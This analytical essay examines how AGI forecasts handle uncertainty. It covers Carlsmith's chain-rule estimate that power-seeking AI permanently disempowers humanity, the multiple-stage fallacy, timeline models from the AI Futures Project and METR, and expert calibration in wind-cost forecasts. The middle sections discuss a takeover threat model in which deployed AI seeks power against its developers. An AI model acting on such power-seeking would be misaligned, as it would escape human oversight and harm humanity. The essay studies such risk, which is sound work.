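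Starting from the decision still requires probabilities. If doubling the fund is expensive, the treasury has to judge whether the extreme scenario is likely enough to justify the cost. The method also works best when people know how their system fails, because a stress test covers only the failures its designers think of. Water managers have seen reservoirs run dry, but nobody has a complete list of what AGI could break.

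### From climate to AGI

The same arithmetic applies to any chain of estimates, so a forecaster of AGI's effects should not combine the earliest arrival, the fastest adoption and the largest job losses and call the result one end of an 80% interval.

The climate results also suggest caution about the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which AI progress accounted for about 5% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts, both to 2030 and to 2050. In climate forecasts, the share of uncertainty due to emissions grows over time because the scenarios keep separating until 2100. The survey's scenarios stop in 2030, so it could not show a similar increase in the share due to AI progress. Successive generations of climate models also give very different estimates of the emissions share at mid-century, 26% and 65%, so a single survey can't settle the equivalent share for AI.

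Climate models share physics that scientists have tested independently, such as the conservation of energy and the way gases absorb heat, and researchers can compare the models with more than a century of temperature records. Even so, Hawkins and Sutton think their estimates of uncertainty are probably too low, because the available models don't cover every possibility. They also warn that the spread between predictions is not the same as the size of the errors. Models of AGI's effects have no shared, tested core, and no society has yet gone through the whole chain from AGI's arrival to its long-term effects. Close agreement between these models might therefore mean only that their authors made similar assumptions.

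Forecasters can still check the early links in the chain. METR's measurements at Anthropic ruled out most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, and data on adoption and productivity could do the same for economic models. But these data describe weaker AI, whose effects may be a poor guide to those of AGI. Past warming helps predict future warming because the same process drives both in the same direction. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, wages rise before they collapse. An economist who weighted models by how well they matched the rising wages could end up favouring models in which wages never collapse.

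## Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps

Some of AGI's possible outcomes, including the worst, happen only if several other things happen first. An AI system cannot take control from humanity unless somebody builds it, it seeks power and people fail to stop it. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. The chain rule of probability gives the exact form, here for three steps:

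P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The last factor is the probability of C in a world where A and B have happened. Forecasters can easily use the probability of C as it looks today instead, which is correct only if C is independent of A and B. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a paediatrician who made this mistake by multiplying the probabilities of single cot deaths to estimate the probability of two in the Clark family. If the children shared a genetic or household cause, a second death was much more likely than the first.

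### Six premises about power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) used the chain rule to estimate the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. The argument concerns AI that makes and carries out plans, understands how to gain and keep power, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. This is a lower bar than AGI because the AI has to excel at only some tasks. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

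| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek unintended power is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
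| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's fourth probability, 65% for power-seeking AI causing a trillion dollars of damage, applies only to worlds where safe versions are much harder to build and developers have strong reasons to build something. In those worlds, Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to go ahead and put pressure on the rest. Without those conditions, so much damage might seem unlikely, especially since Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to warn people first. The fifth premise gets only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the loss of all human control.

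Carlsmith's low and high estimates for each premise gave products from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

### When the first premise becomes certain

The first premise is an arrival forecast that now looks too low. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that AI would reach the milestone by 2070. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that it would reach a more demanding one, being better than top experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028.

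If the first premise is certain, the product rises from 5.1% to 7.9% (5.1% divided by the premise's original probability of 0.65). In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith explained that the original estimate was too low because it implied about 92% confidence that humanity would be fine even after such systems existed. Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that when facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion.

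By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 had risen above 10%. Even certainty about arrival would raise the product only to 7.9%, so Carlsmith must also have raised some of the later probabilities or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the six premises, but did not publish a new set of numbers. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to the six premises, so it isn't a direct update of the 5%.

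Replacing 65% with 1 and leaving the other probabilities unchanged is correct only for someone who learns only that such AI will be feasible by 2070. In practice, people will also learn when it arrived and what it is like. When Carlsmith gave the third premise 40% in 2021, he took into account that researchers had 50 years to make progress on controlling AI's objectives. If the AI arrives in 2028, they will have had seven. Suppose an early arrival raises the third, fourth and fifth probabilities by ten percentage points each. The product is then 14% instead of 7.9%. If the first such systems turn out to be easy to control and the same three probabilities fall by ten points, the product is 3.8%, which is lower than it was before anyone knew that the AI would arrive.

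A forecaster can also predict some increase in worry. Carlsmith gives an example, suggested by the researcher Katja Grace, of a boat heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passengers should therefore expect an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and lower it to zero. This is consistent with their current estimate because the average is still 8%.

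In the same way, someone who accepted Carlsmith's original figures should have expected their estimate of the risk to rise as AI advanced, but only to 7.9%. If it jumped to 50% when the AI arrived, either they had learned something besides the AI's arrival, or their earlier probabilities had not reflected what they believed.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance. The product is 1.6%, and Silver's published estimate was 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's 50% per stage implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of winning the nomination.

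In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. The chain rule is exact, so the fault must be in the probabilities or in the list of steps. Yudkowsky attributes the fallacy to three errors.

The first is failing to update enough on the earlier steps. An invented model of Trump's campaign shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each with 40% probability. Before the race begins, his chance of passing any given stage is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%, or 50%, the same as Silver's figure. But a weak candidate would rarely pass four stages, so after seeing Trump pass four, we should be 86% sure that he is strong.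 His chance of passing the last two is then 72%, close to the markets' figure, and his chance of passing all six from the start was 11% rather than 1.6%. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should make this adjustment tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

The second error is leaving out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith accepts that, for this reason, the six premises give only a lower limit. For example, somebody might build power-seeking AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Other kinds of catastrophe can matter as much. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimated a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070, and 12% when all other AGI-related catastrophes were included.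 In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that any estimate of AI's existential risk is also subject to "state-space uncertainty", doubt about whether the list of possible situations is complete, which remains however carefully the listed steps are estimated.

The third error is reluctance to give probabilities near 100%. If each of six steps has a true conditional probability of 95%, the chance of all six is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% gets 26%. With ten steps, the figures are 60% and 11%. People who have read about the dangers of overconfidence may be especially prone to this error.

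### Fewer steps, or different ones

Yudkowsky criticized Jeff Kaufman, among others, for his estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, that he had included only one route because it was far more likely than the others, and that before calling the method a fallacy he wanted to see more examples of people using it and whether it had been useful. His reply answers the charge that he ignored how each step depends on the earlier ones, but it doesn't show that he adjusted enough for this. His estimate had around 30 steps, and it is hard for anyone to imagine a world where the first 29 have gone well.

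Carlsmith foresaw all three problems and tried a version with only three premises: 65% that the AI is feasible, 35% that safe versions are much harder to build, and 20% that deployed systems then cause an existential catastrophe. The product was again about 5%. This agreement is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith already knew the earlier answer and was used to thinking in six steps.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) provides a somewhat better check. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, asking for the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI is invented, and then directly for the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The products are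 lower than the direct answers, as Yudkowsky would predict, but only by a fifth to a quarter, and some of that gap could come from routes to catastrophe outside the six steps.

The estimate also depends on which outcome is divided into steps. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong, when it may be more natural to ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach lasting safety. Suppose safety requires that researchers solve alignment, that every leading developer uses the solution and that nobody steals and misuses the AI. With an invented 70% for each, the chance of safety is 34%. When the steps lead to safety, reluctance to give high probabilities makes the danger look larger instead of smaller.

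Refusing to list the steps is no safer, because a single vivid story can hide an unlikely step. If five steps each have a 90% chance and a sixth has a 10% chance, the whole story has a 6% chance, but a reader who finds most of it convincing may well guess closer to 50%. Carlsmith makes the same point about short arguments, and admits feeling that the six premises describe "a very specific way things could go". The tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it is called the conjunction fallacy. However, *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a reference article on Yudkowsky's argument, warns that people who know about this fallacy may be too easily persuaded by long chains of steps.

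### Uncertainty about each step

Froolow ran the survey to make a different argument, that experts overestimate the risk because they ignore how uncertain each step is. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems likely to contain many civilisations but shows no sign of any besides ours. Multiplying the best guesses gives a large average number of civilisations, but the guesses are so uncertain that there could still be a good chance that ours is the only one.

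Froolow picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Froolow concluded that the risk is probably below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

Low products are common because one low answer is enough to produce them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and no later step can raise that, since a probability cannot exceed 100%. The factors in estimates of climate impacts and economic quantities can exceed one, so a factor of two can cancel a factor of a half. The effect also requires wide disagreement about the probabilities. When Froolow varied Carlsmith's probabilities by no more than 1%, the products stayed close to the original.

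Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. Each step has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on facts that nobody knows yet, and the two values are equally likely.

| First step | Second step | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of this case if the steps are independent | Chance if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 25% | 0% |
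| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 25% | 50% |

If the two probabilities are independent, the risk is below 10% in three cases out of four, and the median is 0.09. Froolow is therefore right that most of the probability can fall on low-risk worlds. But uncertainty about independent steps spreads out the risk without lowering its mean. The mean here is 0.25, the same as a forecaster would get by ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying 0.5 by 0.5.

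If the two probabilities are always equal, perhaps because both depend on how hard AI is to control, the mean risk is 0.41. The chain rule gives the same answer. The first step has a 50% chance of happening, and if it does, there is a 90% chance that both probabilities are high. The second step then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. A forecaster who used 0.5 for both steps would make the first of Yudkowsky's errors.

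Froolow's 1.6% is a geometric mean, the 5,000th root of the 5,000 products multiplied together. In the two-step example, the geometric mean is 0.09 whether or not the probabilities move together, even though the actual chance of catastrophe rises from 25% to 41% when they do. Geometric means also don't behave like probabilities, because the values for the catastrophe happening and not happening don't add up to 1. If the steps are independent, those values are 0.09 and 0.63.

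The ordinary mean of Froolow's 5,000 products was about 9.7%, six times the geometric mean. Multiplying the average answers gives an even higher figure, 18.7%, probably because Froolow averaged them as odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100%.

In the comments on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked whether a geometric mean over possible worlds could in any sense be somebody's probability. Another defended a related average, the geometric mean of odds, as a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, but noted that Ord and others had objected. Combining people's forecasts is a separate task from averaging over possible worlds. A single forecaster's probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of its probabilities in each world, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each world is.

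Froolow also concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are correlated. It picks each answer at random, so it can combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether people could contain a rogue system. Somebody who is pessimistic about the first is probably more pessimistic about the second, and mixing the answers removes that link. Restoring the link would raise the mean risk but could increase the number of very safe worlds. In the two-step example, the share of worlds with a risk below 3% rises from 25% to 50% when the probabilities move together.

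### When the mean is enough

Suppose a ticket pays £100 if both steps happen. If the steps are independent, its fair price is £25, even though the risk is below 10% in most worlds. Somebody who sold tickets for £9, the price based on the median or geometric mean risk, would lose an average of £16 on each. The buyer doesn't need to know whether the 25% comes from one world with a 25% risk or from several worlds with very different risks.

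The spread matters if people can learn which case is true before they act. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution costing 20 would prevent it. With a mean risk of 25%, the expected loss is 25 units, so the precaution is worth taking. If people could first learn which of the four equally likely cases was true, they would take it only when the risk was 81%. They would then spend an average of 5 units on the precaution and lose an average of 4.75 to catastrophes in the other three cases. The total of 9.75 is 10.25 less than the cost of always taking the precaution, so the information would be worth up to 10.25 units. If the risk were 25% in every case, the information would be worth nothing.

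The spread also matters if people face the same risk repeatedly. Froolow assumes that only one AGI is ever invented. If humanity instead builds ten, each with an independent 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving all ten is 6%. If all ten share the same unknown risk, taken from the two-step example with independent steps, the mean risk per system is still 25%, but the chance of surviving all ten is 42%, because in most worlds each system is fairly safe.

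Froolow concludes that funders should spend less on asking when AGI will arrive and more on asking whether alignment will turn out to be easy. Carlsmith's original numbers partly support this. Confirming the first premise, on arrival, would raise the product from 5.1% to 7.9%, while confirming the third, on the difficulty of building safe systems, would raise it to 12.8%. But this comparison holds the other premises fixed, and a forecaster who learned that the AI would arrive in 2028 would have reason to change the probability of the third premise as well.

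## Uncertainty about the model that produces the date

The most detailed forecasts of when AGI will arrive come from simulations that vary the inputs and keep the equations fixed. The spread of their results shows how uncertain the date would be if the equations were right. Doubt about the equations is called structural uncertainty. Running the simulations more times cannot reveal it, and an 80% interval that leaves it out is usually too narrow.

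The AI Futures Model makes a good test, because the modellers have revised it several times in public and compared their forecasts with events.

### Whether each doubling gets easier

Until August 2026, the model used task length to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. This method requires an assumption about whether each doubling of task length takes more or less time than the one before. In an invented example, AI is 15 doublings short of the target and the next doubling takes four months.

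| Each doubling takes | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.6 years |
| The same time | 5.0 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 10.6 years |

In the first case, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so the choice of target hardly affects the date.

The AI Futures Model measures the doublings in effective compute instead of months, but the assumption affects its forecasts just as much. According to Thomas Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, changing this setting alone could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that task length is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the setting. Lifland and colleagues accept much of this. They call the method's weaknesses "huge" and are unsure whether any finite task length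 corresponds to an automated coder.

The setting is technically an input that a simulation can vary, but it also changes the model's structure by determining whether the curve is exponential or much steeper. Modellers can often turn a structural doubt like this into an input, but the simulated range doesn't account for doubts that nobody has thought of.

### The critique of the AI 2027 model

The model published alongside *AI 2027* in 2025 did not vary the rate at which doublings speed up. Its forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the length of task AI can do takes exactly 10% less time than the last. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code that year and found that, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches an infinite task length after 45 months, whatever the starting length. Even AI that could do only a nanosecond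 of human work in 2025 would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The two main forecasters disagreed about the task length such a coder must handle, one choosing 1.5 months and the other ten years, but AI on this curve reaches those two lengths about half a year apart.

titotal also fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 measurements. They fitted about equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite task length and the other a length of a few months. No simulation that uses only one of these curves can show how little the data favour it.

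titotal also ran the equations backwards. They implied that AI research was going about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at 3% to 30%. titotal found that the simulation didn't use a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but instead used dates the forecasters had picked themselves. Eli Lifland replied that the curve had informed those picks.

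Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 and conceded several mistakes, including a widely shared graph that did not represent the model's typical output. They still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Their fuller answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, points out that they never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and argues that intuition plus modelling is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but it doesn't answer titotal's complaint that readers saw code and probability curves and took them for stronger evidence than the judgements behind them.

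By the time the critique appeared, Lifland had already let the 10% figure vary, in a revision that moved the dates about two years later. The replacement model of December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes this largely to the assumption that AI would help less before coding is fully automated.

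In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements explain part of the change and judgement explains the rest. Kokotajlo had cut the task length that an automated coder must handle from three years to one because he found the model Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. If task length doubles every four months, that decision alone accounts for about six months of the change in his median (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings).

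### METR's model with eight inputs

Kwa built the simpler model partly to escape the dependence on task length. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the rate at which it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, so at 99% automation each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human labour. Extra researchers get in each other's way, so with α at 0.2, a value within Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast (100^0.2). The exponent β represents how much harder further improvements become to find as S grows.

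The second equation converts capability into automation. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly AI takes over the rest. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026 and that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year.

| | AI Futures Model | METR's model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 33 | 8 |
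| Use of task length | Main evidence until August 2026 | None |
| Full automation | AI can eventually do all coding | AI approaches 100% but never reaches it |
| Research taste | A separate skill | Not modelled separately |
| Takeoff to superintelligence | Covered | Not covered |

In the median simulation, AI becomes able to do 99% of AI research in 2032. That is close to Lifland's median for the automated coder at the time, but two to three years later than Kokotajlo's. The milestones differ, and Kwa deliberately made several cautious assumptions. METR concludes that the larger model's findings are fairly robust to simplification, though Kwa tested only some simplifications. Kwa based the smaller model on the larger one and took its inputs from other forecasting models and from asking around, so the two models share much of their structure and evidence.

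Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or somebody deliberately slows it. In the model, a later date requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. But Kwa describes a wall as a combination in which growth in chips and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new things to scale up. The sensitivity analysis varied the eight inputs one at a time and did not estimate how likely that combination is.

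Kwa puts little weight on the exact dates, and also acknowledges that the note took about 15 hours and leaves out feedback from the wider economy. Testing the model on earlier years isn't feasible, because AI automated hardly any research before 2025.

### Three methods, three forecasters

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives to task length. The first is coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They subtract one to get the gain due to AI, then extrapolate that gain as an exponential. Kokotajlo's central inputs were a present uplift of 2, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the simple version of the method gives May 2028.

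The model's date depends a good deal on the starting figure for AI uplift. A METR study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who valued AI were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an estimate of 4. The date moves to spring 2030 with a starting uplift of 1.04 and to September 2027 with one of 4.

The second alternative is revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess what a company's revenue would be when it first had an automated coder.

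Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date "independently", and became slightly more confident. How much their agreement should raise his confidence depends on what the methods share. Each method sets only the effective compute that an automated coder requires, and the same equations, with the same projections of chips and staff, then turn that into a date. One person also chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs.

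A short calculation shows what sharing costs. If n estimates each have a standard deviation s, and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, their average has this standard deviation:

s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Suppose, with invented figures, that each method's date has a standard deviation of three years. Averaging three independent methods would reduce that to 1.7 years. If the methods have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 2.8 years, so the average is little more precise than a single method's date. Close agreement between the dates doesn't show whether the methods are independent, because a shared error moves all the dates the same way.

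Kokotajlo's fourth check was to measure how fast events were following the *AI 2027* story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to 75%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. This check uses new data, but it assumes that the world is following the path Kokotajlo helped to write, only at a different speed.

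The three forecasters used the same model and saw the same evidence, then each adjusted the model's results by judgement. These are their August forecasts for the automated coder.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

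The medians are about two years apart, but the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Different inputs explain some of this difference. Lifland also moved the dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, and Halstead thought the model's results were overconfident. Recent data provide some evidence about the next few years but very little about what might hold AI back for decades, so the late tail mostly reflects each forecaster's opinion of the model. A forecast of employment in 2050 depends much more on that tail than on the median.

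More data will not necessarily reduce uncertainty about when AGI arrives. One of the modellers at the AI Futures Project, replying to a reader of its blog, expected another year of evidence to reduce the uncertainty on average, but to increase it if AGI began to look further away, because the remaining probability would then spread over more years.

### As fast as is technically feasible

All the August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the project's documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

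The difference matters a lot for predictions about society. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If there were a 30% chance (an invented figure) that governments or companies hold development back until after that date, regardless of what is technically possible, the chance of one arriving by then would be 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. The chance of a slowdown probably varies, though, because governments are more likely to step in if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Forecasts that assume full speed therefore leave out that a slowdown would remove mainly the earliest dates. They also leave out how it would change the society that AGI eventually enters, since a country that has just argued over a pause will probably have new regulators and new laws.

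### The November revision

The most recent update, in November 2026, was a harder test of the model, because METR's findings at Anthropic implied a speed-up that fewer than 4% of the August simulations had reached. All the forecasters now expect AI to become able to replace every human AI researcher during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Lifland had written that his later date for the superhuman coder, 2030, looked better than the old *AI 2027* model's December 2028, but the November forecast makes even December 2028 look late.

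When an event that a model gave a 4% chance happens, the cause may be bad luck or a bad model. Suppose the modellers had been 90% sure that their equations were roughly right, and that a better model would have given the event a 30% chance. By Bayes' theorem, they should now be about 55% sure (0.9 × 4% = 3.6%, against 0.1 × 30% = 3%). Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. Their main fix was to keep only the simulations that matched METR's estimates, which updates the inputs but not the equations. If an equation is wrong, the remaining simulations may be those whose inputs happen to offset the error, and they may become inaccurate again later.

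They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Median or projected date for AI that replaces all AI researchers |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matching simulations only | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up gained per capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
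| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates span less than a year and a half, but nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, much of it from METR's report or from what staff said about their own productivity. Tadepalli doubts that AI's help is the main cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. Some explanations of METR's result assume that AI makes each researcher seven times as fast. If that were true, Tadepalli calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier AI instead of an older model, and the median answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has probably also given its researchers far more computing power for experiments. Extra computing power would not feed back on itself as AI research done by AI would. If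 Tadepalli is right, the same measured acceleration would therefore support much later dates, and all five methods could be wrong for the same reason.

Mowshowitz read the same update and put the chance of such AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He noted that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates dramatically shift when things happen.

### Averaging across models

When several models are plausible, a forecaster can weight each one and average their probabilities for each date. The August forecasts combined the three methods this way, and each forecaster chose their own weights. In an invented example, one model gives a mean arrival date of 2029 with a standard deviation of two years, and another gives 2036 with three years. With equal weights, the variance within the models averages 6.5 (half of 4 + 9). Each mean is 3.5 years from the overall mean, which adds 12.25 (3.5²). The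 combined standard deviation is 4.3 years (√18.75), larger than either model's, and about two thirds of the variance comes from the difference between the models' means.

An average reflects only the models in the set. If they all rely on the assumption that companies can keep adding chips, so does the average, however many models there are. Updating the weights on evidence does not remove the problem. If each new observation is twice as likely under the first model as under the second, the odds after ten observations are 1,024 to one in favour of the first. The average is then almost as narrow as the first model alone, with a standard deviation of about two years. But the observations show only that the first model is better than the second, and both may be badly wrong.

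A forecaster can reserve some weight for models that nobody has written down. Halstead in effect did this by lowering the probability that an automated coder arrives by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. This is equivalent to giving the model 86% to 89% of the weight and the rest to a world where no automated coder arrives by either date. The remaining 11% to 14% isn't determined by data and depends on how often Halstead thinks models like this one fail.

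## How well experts forecast new technology

Researchers can partly measure how often technology forecasts fail, because some of the technologies now have known prices or test scores. To test a forecaster's calibration, they check whether events the forecaster thought 10% likely happened about one time in ten, and whether the forecaster's 80% intervals contained the true value four times in five.

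Forecast intervals that contain the true date less often than they should may be too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision, or centred on the wrong date. If errors follow a normal curve, an 80% interval half as wide as it should be contains the true date 48% of the time, and the remaining dates fall equally often before and after it. An 80% interval of the right width but centred one standard deviation too late contains the true date 60% of the time, and almost all the remaining dates fall before it.

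Both faults affect any outcome calculated from the dates, even if every conditional forecast is perfect. Suppose the dates in the three-date example are right, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and 5% extra growth a year. Suppose also that two other forecasters use the same probabilities but different dates.

| Forecaster | Dates | Mean output in 2040 (no-AGI path = 1) | Chance of AGI before 2030 | Chance of AGI after 2040 |
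|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2028, 2034, 2045 | 1.39 | 30% | 30% |
| Too narrow | 2031, 2034, 2039 | 1.33 | 0% | 0% |
| Five years late | 2033, 2039, 2050 | 1.15 | 0% | 30% |

The forecaster with the narrow range gets the average nearly right but rules out the two cases most likely to disrupt a plan. The late forecaster loses more than half of the expected gain.

Overprecision also makes the date look less important than it is. Suppose the date contributes half of an outcome's variance, and the outcome changes in proportion to the date. If a forecaster's distribution of dates has half the correct standard deviation, the variance from the date shrinks to a quarter of its true size. With the rest of the variance unchanged, the forecaster would put the date's share at 20% (0.25 ÷ 1.25).

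### The cost of wind and solar power

In 2015, 163 wind experts estimated what wind power would cost in later decades. They did so in a structured survey, called an expert elicitation, which Wiser, Jenni and colleagues report in *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*. For a typical project, each expert gave a median cost, a low cost with a 10% chance that the true cost would be lower, and a high cost with a 10% chance that it would be higher. The low and high costs form an 80% interval.

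Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of onshore wind power fell by 28% to 36%, and that of offshore wind by 28% to 49%. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) found in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* that both costs fell far below even the median expert's low-cost forecast. A well-calibrated expert's low-cost forecast should prove too high about one time in ten. Most of the experts missed, but because they were all forecasting the same prices, this is closer to one bad surprise than to a hundred separate failures. Several earlier expert surveys on solar power had also underestimated how far costs would fall.

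Cheap loans and cheap steel explain a little of the experts' error. The researchers had told the experts to ignore such factors, and allowing for them narrows the gap by only about 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Governments also began to auction contracts, which forced developers to compete on price. The experts had correctly named larger turbines as the most important source of savings, but turbines grew faster than they expected. By 2019, less than a third of the way from 2014 to 2030, turbine growth had already reached 44% to 48% of what the experts expected by 2030.

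Extending past trends would not have worked better than asking experts. Historically, each doubling of the world's onshore wind capacity had cut costs by 10% to 20%, but from 2014 to 2019 each doubling cut them by 35% to 46%. Offshore wind costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extending that trend would probably have predicted a further rise, while the experts correctly predicted a fall.

When Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts, the new group expected costs in 2050 to be 43% to 54% lower than the first group had. But both groups expected similar percentage falls from the cost at the time they answered, so the 2020 group had updated the starting point and kept roughly the same rate of decline. That may turn out to be right, since the fast decline between the surveys could have been an exception. An AI forecaster makes the same kind of revision by raising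 their estimate of current ability after every new model, but never their estimate of how fast ability is rising.

The more accurate of the 2015 experts were more optimistic about costs and left a wider gap between their low and median figures. The type of employer made no difference to accuracy. Optimism helped because costs happened to fall, and would have hurt if they hadn't, but a wider range gives some protection either way.

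*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from trend lines. The researchers generated forecasts as of various past years and checked them against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. The trend lines followed either Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily with time, or Wright's law, in which they fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production.

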